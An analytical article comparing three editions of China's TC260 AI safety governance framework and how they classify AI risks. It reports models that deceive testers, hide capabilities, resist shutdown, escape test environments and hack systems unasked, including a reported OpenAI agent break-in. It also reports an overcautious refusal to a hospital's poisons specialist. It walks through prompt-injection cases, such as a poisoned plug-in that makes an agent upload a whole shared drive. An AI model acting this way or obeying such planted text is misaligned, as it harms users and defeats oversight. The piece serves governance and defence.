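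In version 3.0, TC260 sorts the risks inside the technology itself into four groups: models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities with their operating environment. The 2024 edition had three groups, with models and algorithms combined in one.

A risk that is missing from 1.0 and present in 3.0 could have been added in either 2.0 or 3.0. The 2025 column below lists what Geopolitechs, Sheehan and Singer, Jiang and Lin report about 2.0. A dash means only that none of them mentions the risk as part of 2.0.

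| Group in 3.0 | Risk in 3.0 | Closest match in 1.0 (2024) | Reported in 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Hallucination | Unreliable output | Hallucination |
| | Unreliable safety mechanisms | A remark in an application risk | Open models only: spreading defects, "malicious models" |
| | Injection attacks | Adversarial attack; the tampering part of "stealing and tampering" | Adversarial attacks |
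| | Departure from expected behaviour | Uncontrollable AI, an application risk | Escape from human control, a derivative risk |
| Algorithms | Poor explainability | Explainability | Explainability, as a technical measure |
| | Bias and discrimination | Bias and discrimination | Bias |
| | Weak robustness | Robustness | Robustness |
| Data | Improper content | Part of "improper content and poisoning" | – |
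| | Unclear sources | None; a measure recommended legitimate sources | – |
| | Poor annotation | Unregulated annotation | – |
| | Poisoning | Part of "improper content and poisoning" | Poisoning |
| | Improper processing | Illegal collection and use; data leakage | Privacy leakage |
| | False information about individuals | None | – |
| | Flawed synthetic data | None | – |
| Computing and environment | Computing power | Computing infrastructure; the theft part of "stealing and tampering" | Flaws in chips, probably as an application risk |
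| | Components | Defects and backdoors | Flaws in software, probably as an application risk |
| | Supply chain | Supply chain | Supply-chain security, as a governance measure |

### Why models and algorithms are now separate

An algorithm is a procedure, such as the method for adjusting a neural network during training. A model is what the procedure produces, a finished set of weights that can answer questions or recognise images. The two groups in TC260's list of inherent risks roughly follow this distinction, although TC260 doesn't define it there.

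The three algorithm risks are the first three entries of the 2024 list, in the same order and with little change. They apply to every kind of machine learning, not only chatbots. They would cover, for example, a bank's credit-scoring system that turns down applicants from one district because its designers gave too much weight to postcodes. The 2024 entry on bias named ethnicity, religion, nationality and region, while the 2026 entry refers only to unfair or discriminatory results.

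The model group mostly covers faults that matter in large general-purpose models. In 1.0, TC260 described hallucination as untrue or unreasonable content that a model presents as fact. It now adds that hallucination happens because a model has to fit a complicated world using limited data, and because decisions based on statistics can't be absolutely reliable. The definition also includes output that strays from material the user supplied, so an assistant that adds a penalty clause to its summary of a contract is hallucinating, even if most contracts of that type contain one. Another entry covers models that break rules to finish a task or deceive their testers, a subject close to loss of control.

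The groups overlap. TC260 attributes hallucination to the statistical method, so it could have gone under algorithms. Robustness includes resistance to malicious interference, which overlaps with the model group's entry on attacks. The split probably dates from 2026, since Lin's article on 2.0 listed bias, robustness and adversarial attacks together as technical risks. That grouping may have been Lin's own, however.

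Dividing risks by component, even untidily, helps a company decide which part of a system to examine, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous the system is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper that compares risk frameworks, reports that some leading AI developers start with that danger, classifying risks by what a model can do and setting capability thresholds.

### Faults in closed models and open models

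TC260 begins the entry on unreliable safety mechanisms by warning that any model won't properly absorb the rules if developers do too little alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave. Such a model might refuse a plain request for a bomb recipe but supply one when the user asks for it as part of a story.

TC260 then criticises closed and open models for different reasons. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and usually offers access over the internet. Because the developer alone designs the safeguards, the rules are opaque, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users can't adjust them. The safeguards may also misjudge context. For example, a closed model might refuse to answer a hospital poisons specialist's question about lethal doses because it failed to distinguish a doctor from a poisoner. The hospital couldn't see which rule caused the refusal or switch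 it off for its specialists.

Developers have too little control over open models. Users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot update or repair every copy. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, supports this part of the entry, arguing that no one can contain an open model after its release. The report also credits open models with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools, whereas TC260's entry lists only faults for both kinds of model.

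Some of these faults are more dangerous than others. Opaque rules frustrate the hospital and leave a regulator unsure what the rules are, but the developer of a closed model can still correct or withdraw it. Open models are easier to examine because anyone can test them without permission. But publishing the weights doesn't make the rules transparent, because people can't read in them what the developer trained the model to refuse.

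The comparison is probably new in 2026. Version 1.0 had only a remark, in its entry on content, that a model without robust security mechanisms might respond to harmful input with illegal output. The warnings in 2.0 that Sheehan and Singer describe concern open models, and none of the published accounts mentions similar criticism of closed ones. Criticising both may also have been easier politically than singling out open models, which the government has generally supported.

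It is still difficult to find out how reliable a safeguard is. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News in the week of the launch that China still lacked regular professional testing of guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an assessment system that combines companies' own evaluations with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Closed models make outside verification the hardest part, so such a system would depend heavily on how much access their developers give.

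### Where model theft and adversarial attack went

Version 3.0 splits up the 2024 entry on "stealing and tampering." TC260 moved the altering of weights and the planting of backdoors into a new entry on injection attacks. Theft of weights now appears under computing power, as a possible result of flaws in chips and other infrastructure. The recovery of sensitive information that a model absorbed in training falls under data processing.

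The 17 entries don't clearly cover one kind of theft, in which a rival could send a chatbot a million questions and train its own model on the replies, without touching the original weights or exploiting a flaw in a chip. The 2024 entry was broad enough to include this. It also listed intellectual property violations and leaked business secrets as possible harms, and neither appears in the three entries that replaced it.

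Version 3.0 places adversarial attacks under injection attacks, along with the insertion of malicious instructions into a model's input, which version 1.0 didn't spell out. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the screening system to rank that candidate first. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it processes as the same kind of text, so it may follow instructions contained in a document.

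TC260 also changed its description of the harm. In the 2024 edition, an adversarial attack leads to incorrect output and perhaps to operational failure. In the 2026 version, an attacker gets the model past its guardrails so that it produces illegal information. The new entry better describes how the applicant's trick works, but the old one better describes the damage, since the trick produces a bad ranking and nothing illegal. The emphasis on illegal output fits Chinese regulators' long-standing concern with content.

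Altered weights fit awkwardly in the same entry as injection attacks. Anyone who can type into a chat window can attempt an injection, but changing the weights requires access to the files. A company needs to filter and separate inputs to defend against injection, while strict access rules and file integrity checks help against tampering. Leone de Castris's taxonomy also counts model theft as an adversarial attack, so TC260 has moved only part of the way towards that scheme.

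### More detail on data

TC260 turned four data risks into seven. It separated poisoning from improper content, combined illegal collection with leakage, kept annotation and added three entries.

The entry on unclear sources covers developers who keep no record of their training data or take no effective steps to ensure that it came from legal sources. If a developer without such a record learns that a text collection it bought two years earlier contains stolen medical files, it may not know which of its models were trained on them. Version 1.0 recommended using data from legitimate sources but didn't treat missing records as a risk. It listed content that infringes intellectual property among the faults of training data. The 2026 entry on improper content doesn't mention infringement, which now seems to fall under the legality of sources.

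Poisoning is now a danger after training as well as before it. Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, and agents may keep notes from earlier tasks. TC260 warns that attackers can tamper with knowledge bases, document stores, web pages and agent memories. If someone changes the refund limit in a shop's knowledge base from 100 yuan to 10,000, the shop's chatbot may start promising the larger sum that day, even though its weights haven't changed.

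Poisoned documents are easier to correct than a poisoned model, which may need retraining. They are also easier to plant, particularly when a system reads the open web, because an attacker only has to publish a page. Version 2.0 already covered systems that retrieve documents, but the passages Jiang quotes are about the risk of extremists using them to find knowledge about weapons. Agent memory was probably added in 2026, the year TC260 gave agents their own category.

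The entry on improper processing gives a fuller account of how leaks happen. Knowledge and sensitive details from training data remain hidden in a model's parameters, and TC260 lists the failure to make a model "forget" them as one cause of leaks. If a hospital deletes a patient's letter from its files, a model that has already learned the patient's phone number still retains it, and a persistent user may be able to extract it through carefully chosen questions.

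A model can also harm people by getting their details wrong. Asked about a local teacher, a chatbot might confuse the teacher with a namesake and report a conviction for fraud. Version 3.0 gives hallucinations about identifiable people a separate entry under data. The reason is probably legal, since the entry's wording closely follows China's Personal Information Protection Law, which requires those who handle personal information to ensure its quality and to prevent inaccurate or incomplete information from harming people's rights. Wang Zhiwei told CCTV News that for risks like this, where AI overlaps with the protection of personal information, both the specific compliance requirements and the technical tools still needed strengthening.

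### How synthetic data can damage a model

Synthetic data is artificial material for training AI, such as invented medical records or questions and answers written by another model. It can be useful when real data is scarce or private. TC260 is concerned about poor quality control, poor coverage of the real range of cases, and the repeated mixing of synthetic data into training sets without anyone identifying or screening it.

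A hypothetical clinic trains a model on 1,000 real case notes, ten of them about a rare disease, and has the model write 1,000 artificial notes. It then trains a second model on the artificial notes alone, has that model write 1,000 more, and keeps repeating the process. In this simplified example, each model over-represents typical cases and writes about the rare disease half as often as its training notes did. Each model also repeats every wrong dose it has learned and adds a wrong dose to 2% of the notes that would otherwise be correct.

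After *k* rounds, the expected number of notes on the rare disease is 10 × (1/2)^*k*, and the number with a wrong dose is 1,000 × (1 − 0.98^*k*).

| Training material | Notes on the rare disease | Notes with a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 10 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Round 2 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Round 3 | 1.25 | 59 |
| Round 4 | 0.6 | 78 |

By the fourth round, there is about an even chance that a batch contains no notes on the rare disease. A model trained on such a batch can't learn that the disease exists, and neither can later models if the clinic keeps using only artificial notes. Meanwhile, wrong doses accumulate because each model is trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct. TC260 describes both effects, the loss of rare or "long-tail" information and the growth of errors and existing biases, and warns that the model's overall performance may decline.

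The speed of the decline depends on the invented percentages, but rare cases can vanish even if a model doesn't favour typical ones. If a disease accounts for one note in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a random batch of 1,000 notes won't include it.

The clinic could avoid most of the damage by including the real notes in every round and checking the doses in artificial notes before reusing them. It could even cover the rare disease better by generating extra examples and having a doctor review them. The problem in TC260's entry is therefore careless use of synthetic data, and banning such data would be a poor response.

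Artificial records don't automatically protect privacy either, since TC260 adds that someone might use them to work out the original data. The clinic's model has only ten real patients to learn from, so it could easily reproduce one patient's age, town and diagnosis in a supposedly invented note.

### Computing, components and foreign supplies

TC260 kept its 2024 list of threats to computing facilities and added flaws in chips, in the platforms that allocate work to them, and in the networks that connect computing centres. It says the consequences can be altered models, stolen weights, interrupted work and hijacked training jobs.

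These consequences are serious because training a large model ties up many chips for a long time, and scheduling software controls those chips. An attacker who controls that software might copy the weights as the system saves them, or change the training so that the finished model has a hidden weakness. The model could be compromised even if the developer's data is clean and the algorithm is sound.

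The components entry covers the software around a model, including development frameworks, code libraries and communication protocols. TC260 has extended it to the skills, plug-ins and service interfaces that agents call, and added bad configuration and poor reliability to the older list of flaws and backdoors. A calendar plug-in that sends a user's appointments to a stranger because of a programming error would be an inherent risk under this entry, even if the agent calling it works perfectly. Wang Zhiwei also found regular testing for backdoors in open-source components lacking.

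Summaries of 2.0 suggest that TC260 treated computing and component flaws as application risks in 2025. If so, 3.0 moved them back to inherent risks. CCTV News presents the new edition as widening governance from single technical steps to the whole process, including data, algorithms, models and the supply chain. For inherent risks, this overstates the change, since 1.0 already had entries on all four.

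The supply-chain clause, which concerns foreign export controls, has hardly changed since 2024. It now refers to technological monopoly instead of the "technology barriers" in the English text of version 1.0, and adds services to the chips, software and tools that China might lose. The entry doesn't define these services, but they could include rented computing power and access to foreign models.

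## How does version 3.0 treat agents, robots, cyberattacks and effects on society?

TC260 made its most visible changes to the application risks. In version 3.0, these begin with three groups that the 2024 edition lacked: AI agents, embodied AI (machines such as robots and driverless cars, which sense and act in the physical world) and threats to cybersecurity. The groups contain eleven risks, some of which closely resemble risks in the 2024 list. The eleven also include several older concerns, such as accidents and emotional dependence.

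### Why carrying out tasks changes the risks

In the preface, TC260 attributes the new edition to advances in AI over the previous year. Models became better at planning long tasks, keeping track of long contexts and reasoning through complex problems, and agents became better at using tools and working across several apps. Companies built these abilities into work assistants, personal assistants and "agent phones", on which an assistant can operate other apps for the user. TC260 says these products are spreading quickly from a few professional settings to the general public.

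The change matters because people usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. If a chatbot recommends the wrong train, the traveller can still check the timetable before buying a ticket, but an agent that books the wrong train has already spent the money. Agents also take many steps, and their mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99^20).

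TC260 sees two main consequences. AI makes cyberattacks more automated, more sophisticated and larger, which disrupts the long-standing contest between attackers and defenders. Dangers that begin online can also spread to the physical world as AI becomes more closely connected to it.

This explains the groups on agents and cybersecurity well, but the group on robots less well. The preface doesn't mention robots, and TC260 could have written much of that group in 2024, because factories and hospitals had already used robots for decades.

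### Eleven risks in three new groups

The last column compares these risks only with 1.0, because the published accounts of 2.0 mention no separate group for agents or robots.

| Group in 3.0 | Risk | What it covers | Closest match in 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, excessive authorisation | None; "data leakage" mentioned unauthorised access |
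| | Reasoning and planning | Misread intentions, straying from the task, hijacked goals | Robustness |
| | Tool calls | Hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated replies, overload | Defects and backdoors |
| | Memory | Improper retention, distortion, contamination, theft | Data leakage; poisoning, but only of training data |
| Embodied AI | Perception | Fooled or jammed sensors, blocked views, sudden changes of light | Adversarial attack; robustness |
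| | Physical action | Injury, damage and disrupted production | Errors in transport and medicine |
| | Contact with people | Mistaken identity, breached bodily boundaries, emotional dependence, unclear responsibility | Confused users, in part |
| | Group coordination | One machine's failure spreading to many | None |
| Cybersecurity | Spread of attack capability | Complex attacks ordered in plain language; autonomous cyber weapons | Abuse for cyberattacks; dual-use technology |
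| | Lagging defences | Failure of defences built on fixed rules and known samples | None |
| | Attacks an agent starts itself | Hacking that no one asked for | None |

### What can go wrong with an agent

Like employees, agents need logins, which someone can steal. A malicious program can also pose as a company's purchasing agent when it contacts a supplier. TC260 lists both risks in the same entry as excessive authorisation, where a company gives an agent more access than its job requires. The entry largely fills the gap that version 1.0 left on how much an agent may do without asking permission.

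An agent can make planning errors even when no one is attacking it. If a user asks it to "clear Friday", it may delete the day's appointments when the user wanted to move them. TC260 attributes planning errors to limits in the agent's design, changes in its surroundings and outside interference. An attacker who interferes may replace the goal altogether, so that an agent asked to compare hotel prices books the attacker's hotel instead.

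The entry on tools covers the outside services that an agent calls. "Tool poisoning" usually means hiding malicious instructions in the description an agent reads to learn how a tool works. A legitimate tool can also return contaminated data, as when a currency service passes on a false exchange rate after a break-in. Overload may happen without an attack, for example when an agent gets stuck in a loop and calls the same service thousands of times.

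According to TC260, agents keep two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds the current task, and long-term memory stores notes as vectors, lists of numbers that let software find notes with similar meanings. An agent might keep a customer's passport number after the job is over, or shorten "do not ship before Friday" to "ship Friday". False information in an agent's memory is more serious because it lasts. If an agent receives a fake email about a supplier changing banks and saves the new account number, it may pay the thief every month.

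None of the four entries covers the risks of several agents working together. TC260 recognises this danger for robots, but software agents can also pass errors to one another, and faster than robots can.

### A poisoned plug-in at the office

In a hypothetical case, a sales manager asks an office agent to turn 300 invoices into a spreadsheet. The IT department has let the agent use the manager's own account, which can open all 40,000 files on the company's shared drive, including contracts and staff records. The agent finds a free conversion plug-in in an online catalogue and reads its description, where an attacker has written that agents must first upload the whole drive for a "compatibility check". The agent uploads everything and then produces a good spreadsheet, so the manager notices nothing.

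| What went wrong | Under 1.0 | Under 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could open 40,000 files for a job that needed 300 | No entry | Agents: identity and permissions |
| The plug-in carried a malicious instruction | Defects and backdoors; adversarial attack | Agents: tool calls. Also two inherent risks, components and injection attacks |
| The agent added the attacker's task to the manager's | Robustness, at a stretch | Agents: reasoning and planning |
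| The attacker received the files | Data leakage | Agents: identity and permissions, which covers sensitive operations |

Under version 1.0, the company would probably have recorded all this as a data leak. That label fairly describes the result but does little to help address the causes, because the technical measures that 1.0 assigns to data leakage concern the contents of training data, and this company hasn't trained a model.

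The new entry on permissions covers a mistake the company made before the attacker did anything, which was to give the agent access to more than the invoice folder. An investigator who found only a leak and a bad plug-in could miss this mistake. If the agent had been able to open only that folder, the same plug-in would have stolen 300 files, less than 1% of the total. The company may never learn to recognise every poisoned plug-in, and it can't retrain the model, but it can decide which folders the agent may open.

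Suppose the agent also saves a note that this plug-in works well. It may choose the plug-in again next month and upload the drive a second time, even if the company has changed the manager's password. The memory entry covers this repeated upload, which did not fit well anywhere in 1.0.

A drawback of the new scheme is that one incident can now fall under as many as six entries. The plug-in alone appears in three. As a component, it is an inherent risk because someone built it badly or maliciously. It becomes an application risk when an agent calls it, and the hidden line is also an injection attack. A company that counts incidents by category would need a rule for choosing one category, or it would count this incident several times.

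### The appendix on managing agents

The four agent entries fill less than a page of the Chinese text, while Appendix 2, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", fills about nine. It is the longest of the three appendices and nearly as long as the entire list of risks. In the English version, the appendix takes up about fourteen pages.

The appendix is titled a risk management framework, which normally means a procedure that an organisation repeats to find risks, judge how serious they are, deal with them and check whether that worked. If TC260 uses the term in this sense, the appendix gives companies a process for handling agents, while the risk list only covers what to look for. The company in the example would need such a process, because the entry on permissions doesn't specify who should decide what an agent may open or how often to review the decision.

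On 1 July, TC260 had separately released security guidelines for deploying and using agents, according to *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from USITO, a trade association for American technology companies in China. The guidelines are meant to help individuals and organisations assess, deploy, run and retire agents in line with China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Retiring agents properly matters because an agent that no one uses any more may still have a working login and customer details in its memory.

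### Robots, drones and driverless cars

A robot needs a reasonably accurate picture of its surroundings to act safely. TC260 lists several ways attackers can distort that picture, including misleading images, sensor interference and false signals. Ordinary conditions can distort it too. A parked van may hide a child from a delivery robot, and low sun may blind a warehouse robot's camera when someone opens a door. Better security would stop only the attackers, but a second sensor in a different position might help in both cases.

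TC260 also traces physical harm from robots to hallucination in the underlying model, perception errors, faulty control algorithms and broken hardware. It gives factories, surgery and transport as settings, and the consequences include disrupted production, damage to the robot and injury to people. A surgical robot could recognise every instrument correctly and still press too hard because of a worn joint, which no test of its AI model would reveal.

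Hallucination is more dangerous in a robot than in a chatbot. If a chatbot wrongly says a shelf is empty, someone can correct it, but a robot acting on the same mistake may push a crate into the boxes already there.

The entry on contact with people, the least technical of the eleven, covers robots that help around the house, keep people company or assist with nursing. Because these robots look or behave like people, users may misunderstand what they are dealing with, become attached to them or be manipulated. TC260 also mentions breaches of bodily boundaries, which could happen if a care robot lifts a patient who has just refused help. It warns that unclear responsibility and missing ethical rules may leave no basis for holding anyone accountable after an accident.

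These concerns need different remedies. A clearer contract can settle whether the manufacturer or the nursing home pays for an injury, but it won't help a lonely resident who has stopped seeing friends. Fixing the robot's faults won't necessarily reduce the resident's attachment, which may grow because the robot works well.

TC260's last entry on embodied AI covers machines that work in groups, such as warehouse robots, drone swarms, production lines and cars that exchange data with roadside equipment. One machine may fail and disturb the others, an attacker may take over one of the machines, or the group may behave in a way that would not be expected from any single machine's program.

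An example shows why this deserves a separate entry. If a warehouse has 200 robots and each breaks down independently on one day in 1,000, then on average one robot stops every five days while the others carry on. If a shared software flaw instead stops all 200 on one day in 1,000, the average number of breakdowns is the same, but the whole warehouse stops about once every three years. A safety test on a single robot could give the same result in both cases.

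### Cyberattacks with and without an attacker

Like version 1.0, version 3.0 covers the use of AI for hacking. It adds that attackers can now order a complex attack in ordinary language. For example, someone who can't program could ask an agent to find every shop in a city that uses an outdated payment system and break into each one. TC260 also warns that attackers may build and spread autonomous cyber weapons.

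Another entry covers lagging defences. Many security products compare files and network traffic with fixed rules or samples of earlier attacks. This works reasonably well when criminals reuse the same program thousands of times, because a sample from one victim can protect everyone else. But an attacker with a capable model can have it rewrite the program for every target, so a sample from one victim may not match what the next one receives.

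TC260 writes that traditional defences face "structural" failure, a strong word for a problem that mainly affects defences based on fixed rules and samples. A system that monitors a program's behaviour can still detect when it starts encrypting every file, even if the attacker has rewritten its code. Defenders can also use AI. TC260 partly allows for this by adding that AI is developing unevenly, which may disturb the balance of security capabilities. The entry doesn't specify whether this balance is between countries or organisations, but a small hospital with old software is likely to be at a disadvantage in either case.

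The third cybersecurity risk is that an agent pursuing a legitimate task breaks a rule and attacks another system on its own, though no one intended an attack. For example, a company might ask an agent to collect prices from a supplier's website. If the site blocks automated visitors, the agent might guess an employee's password and take the prices from the internal database, making the company the source of a break-in.

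According to a box in the text, this can happen because agents now have permission to use networks, run programs and change files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its working environment and live monitoring are all too weak, a mistake in the model's reasoning can lead directly to a real operation. TC260 writes that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly carried out multi-step attack simulations on their own, escaped the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks.

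In a case outside the laboratory, an OpenAI agent got round its restrictions during a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 and broke into another company's system, according to a United Nations panel's briefing described in 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026).

Such cases show that agents can do this, which is enough to justify an entry. They are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary work, because a cybersecurity exercise gives an agent hacking tools and a reason to use them. An office agent collecting prices normally has neither, though it may have broad permissions and nobody monitoring it.

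TC260 raises the question of who is responsible in the case of robots but not in this entry, where the question is just as difficult. The supplier in the example has a clear complaint against the company. The company may answer that its instruction was harmless, and the agent's developer may answer that the company chose the agent's permissions.

### Wen Yuheng's case for a structural shift

Law scholar Wen Yuheng regards the separate listing of agents and robots as a structural shift in how China governs AI. In the CCTV News interview, Wen argued that people in the internet era projected behaviour and information from the real world into cyberspace, and that agents have reversed this direction because what they do in virtual space now affects physical society. China Daily's English version of the interview says that their actions have "a tangible impact in the real world".

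The preface makes this argument almost word for word, warning that risks in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. Wen was commenting on the newly released document, so the agreement mainly shows that Wen described TC260's reasoning accurately, and it doesn't independently confirm the argument.

The risk list fits the argument less well. The harms that TC260 lists under agents are unauthorised access, sensitive operations, wrong decisions and leaked data, all of which can occur without any physical effect. Physical injury appears under embodied AI, where most of the causes are in or near the machine, such as a faulty motor or a blocked camera. The list has no separate entry for the path Wen describes, from an agent's action online to physical harm. If an agent managing a food company's electricity bill switched off the cold store to save money, the case would have to go under misread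 intentions or sensitive operations. The closest entry under embodied AI is an attacker getting into a fleet of machines through the network.

Wen's account also simplifies the history. Malicious software was destroying centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by about 2010, long before AI agents were in use. Version 1.0 already listed a group of "real world" risks, including errors in energy, transport and medicine. Agents have made this kind of spillover into the physical world easier and more common. That is a good reason for new guidance, but the change is not quite a reversal.

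Wen's claim about the structure of the list is better supported. In 2024, TC260 sorted application risks mostly by where the harm falls, so a company had to look under cyberspace, the economy and ethics to find every risk that might apply to one product. TC260 now groups some risks by the kind of system that causes them, so a company about to install an agent can start with the agent entries. But the cybersecurity group is still based on the kind of harm, so an agent that hacks a supplier belongs in two groups.

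Little has changed above that level. The three classes of risk are the same as in 2025, and the official announcement carried by Xinhua doesn't mention agents or robots. Evidence from outside the framework better supports Wen's claim about governance as a whole, because the CAC and two other government bodies had already issued a policy devoted to agents by early May, as Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) records.

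### What happened to the older risks

Version 3.0 adds risks from agents and robots but keeps TC260's earlier entries on content, crime and propaganda. The three new groups of risks take up a little over two of the roughly six pages on application risks in the Chinese text.

The comparison below covers the introduction to the risk list, the inherent risks and the three new groups, but not the later entries in sections 2.2 and 2.3. It can show that TC260 kept a concern, but a concern that seems to have been dropped may still appear in those later entries.

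| Older risk | First listed | Where it appears in 3.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse for cyberattacks | 1.0 | Cybersecurity group | Kept and expanded |
| Accidents in transport and medicine | 1.0 | Embodied AI: physical action | Kept for machines |
| Illegal or false content | 1.0 | Two inherent risks: training data and injection attacks | Kept, at least in part |
| Leaks through staff's use of AI | 1.0 | Agents: permissions and memory | Partly covered |
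| People not realising they are dealing with AI | 1.0 | Embodied AI: contact with people | Kept for humanlike robots |
| "Intelligence divide" between regions | 1.0 | Cybersecurity: lagging defences | A related point about security |
| Emotional dependence | 2.0 | Embodied AI: contact with people | Moved, at least in part |
| Upheaval in the social order; falling demand for labour | 1.0; 2.0 | Definition of derivative risks: social structures | Theme kept |
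| Strain on electricity, land and water | 2.0 | Definition: the environment | Theme kept |
| Weaker ability to learn and create | 2.0 | Definition: culture, probably | Theme probably kept |
| Ethics of research in biology and genetics | 2.0 | Definition: ethics | Theme kept |
| Deepfakes, crime other than hacking, information cocoons, cognitive warfare | 1.0 | No match in these parts | Unclear |

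The 2024 edition covered errors in driving, medical diagnosis and banking in one entry, which the new groups in version 3.0 can divide. A driverless car that misjudges a junction now belongs under embodied AI. A program that misreads a scan and tells a healthy patient to have surgery doesn't, because it doesn't physically act on the patient, although the patient may suffer just as much. Banking errors don't fit there either.

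Leaks by staff have changed in a similar way. In the 2024 entry, an employee pasted a confidential document into a chatbot, and a company could respond by telling staff not to do that. The advice is still sound for chatbots, but it doesn't cover an agent with access to the shared drive, which can expose the document without anyone pasting it.

TC260 still treats illegal output as a serious failure. It says false or biased training data can lead to such output and affect how well a model's values align, and it lists illegal output as the aim of injection attacks. Neither entry contains the phrase "ideological security" from 2024. The omission is weak evidence of a policy change, because "illegal information" in China already includes much political content, and companies must follow the binding rules on it whatever the framework calls the risk.

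Version 3.0 lists emotional dependence among the risks of using robots, next to manipulation and physical injury. In 2025, TC260 classed it as a derivative risk, an effect of humanlike AI on society. The move makes responsibility easier to assign, because the maker of a companion robot can change the product, while no company is responsible for loneliness in general. But most people who grow attached to an AI companion use it only through text or voice on a phone. Embodied AI doesn't include those products, so this entry alone would leave out most of the problem.

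On jobs, energy and ethics, the definition of derivative risks shows that the broad themes remain, but it doesn't mention employment by name and is too short to show whether TC260 has kept its 2025 arguments about labour and data centres. The contents page lists a separate section of technical safeguards against these risks, so TC260 expects developers as well as policymakers to address them.

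## Where do the editions place loss of control and weapons of mass destruction?

TC260 has listed both loss of control and weapons of mass destruction as dangers since the first edition. In 2024 it described loss of control as a possible future risk, but by 2026 it listed part of that risk as a fault of existing models. The 2025 edition explained the danger from weapons much more fully than the first edition had, but at least one of its remedies was almost unchanged.

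"Loss of control" has no settled definition in Chinese writing on AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The glossary separates two senses of the term, one in which a machine stops following its rules or its owner's wishes, and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. A cleaning robot that wanders into the wrong room is out of control in the first sense. If its owner can't switch it off, it is out of control in the second sense too.

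TC260 used the phrase in roughly the first sense in its 2024 entry on accidents, which mentions AI systems going out of control after improper use or an attack. The second sense appears in the last of the 26 entries, on AI that becomes "uncontrollable in the future".

### The last entry on the 2024 list

In that entry, TC260 didn't explain how AI might go from gathering resources and copying itself to becoming self-aware and seizing control, or what early signs to look for.

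The only technical measure that TC260 matched with this risk was emergency controls for AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These controls were better suited to ordinary emergencies. They would not cover an experimental model in a developer's laboratory, where a dangerous new ability would probably appear first.

Other parts of the 2024 text came closer to addressing loss of control. TC260 advised developers to find reliable alignment methods and wanted research on explainability to prevent harm from unintended decisions. It also told users in key sectors to make sure that AI worked under human authorisation and control. But the closing table didn't connect any of this advice with uncontrollable AI, and none of the first edition's four principles mentioned human control.

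### A principle, an appendix and an off switch

In 2025, TC260 moved the risk to the new derivative class and made larger changes elsewhere in the document, including a fifth principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor, said the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

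Version 2.0 also added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first principle calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Jiang writes that the appendix "mandates" human control and value alignment, but that verb is too strong for voluntary guidance.

For example, an AI system that manages an electricity grid might propose cutting power to a district, and an engineer would have to approve the cut. This works if the engineer has time to check the proposal. But an engineer who receives 400 proposals a day may approve them all without reading them, and the system would then in effect make the decisions.

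According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker normally stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it. Geopolitechs calls such measures kill switches. They fit the danger much better than the 2024 measure did, but they work only if the AI can't interfere with them.

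### Part of the risk becomes a fault in models

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the list | Last of the ethical risks, under application risks | Derivative risk | Partly an inherent risk of models; the definition of derivative risks still includes escape from human control |
| Timing | "In the future" | In the future, perhaps after a sudden leap | Industry reports of cases in some models |
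| Behaviour | Gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power | The same | As a model fault: breaks rules, takes permissions and resources, deceives testers, refuses instructions |
| Related principle | None | Trustworthy application and preventing loss of control | The same, with agents as the named example |

The clearest change is item 2.1.1(d) of version 3.0, which covers models that depart from expected behaviour. TC260 warns that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. In a text box, TC260 cites industry reports of individual models that resisted shutdown, concealed their abilities in tests, or left test environments and entered outside systems.

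The new entry, item 2.1.1(d), attributes such behaviour to a model trying to finish its work, whereas the 2024 entry describes an AI that becomes self-aware and seeks power. For example, an assistant with a report due at midnight could treat a shutdown at eleven as an obstacle, without any wish to survive or gain power. Developers can test for this behaviour, but they have no agreed test for self-awareness.

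Classing the behaviour as an inherent risk also makes the developer responsible for it from the start. A model can have the fault before anyone uses it in a hospital or a ministry, so the new entry covers models still in the laboratory, which the 2024 measure left out.

TC260 moved only part of the risk described in the 2024 entry to item 2.1.1(d). Both include taking outside resources, but the new item doesn't include self-replication, self-awareness or seizing control from people. Those may still be in section 2.3, on derivative risks. This comparison doesn't cover that section or the trustworthy-AI appendix, which is still Appendix 3.

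TC260 writes that the behaviour in the text box creates new difficulties in controlling a model, interrupting it and evaluating its safety. Evaluation is especially important because developers and regulators must find a fault before they can correct it. If a model recognises 90 out of 100 tests as tests and behaves well in all of them, but breaks the rules in three of the other ten, its testers will record a failure rate of 3%. In real use, where there are no tests to recognise, the rate could be closer to 30%.

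The off switch that TC260 recommended in 2025 may fail if a model resists shutdown and has permission to change the software that stops it. A company therefore needs to keep the switch where the model can't change it, and to test it while a model is working on a task.

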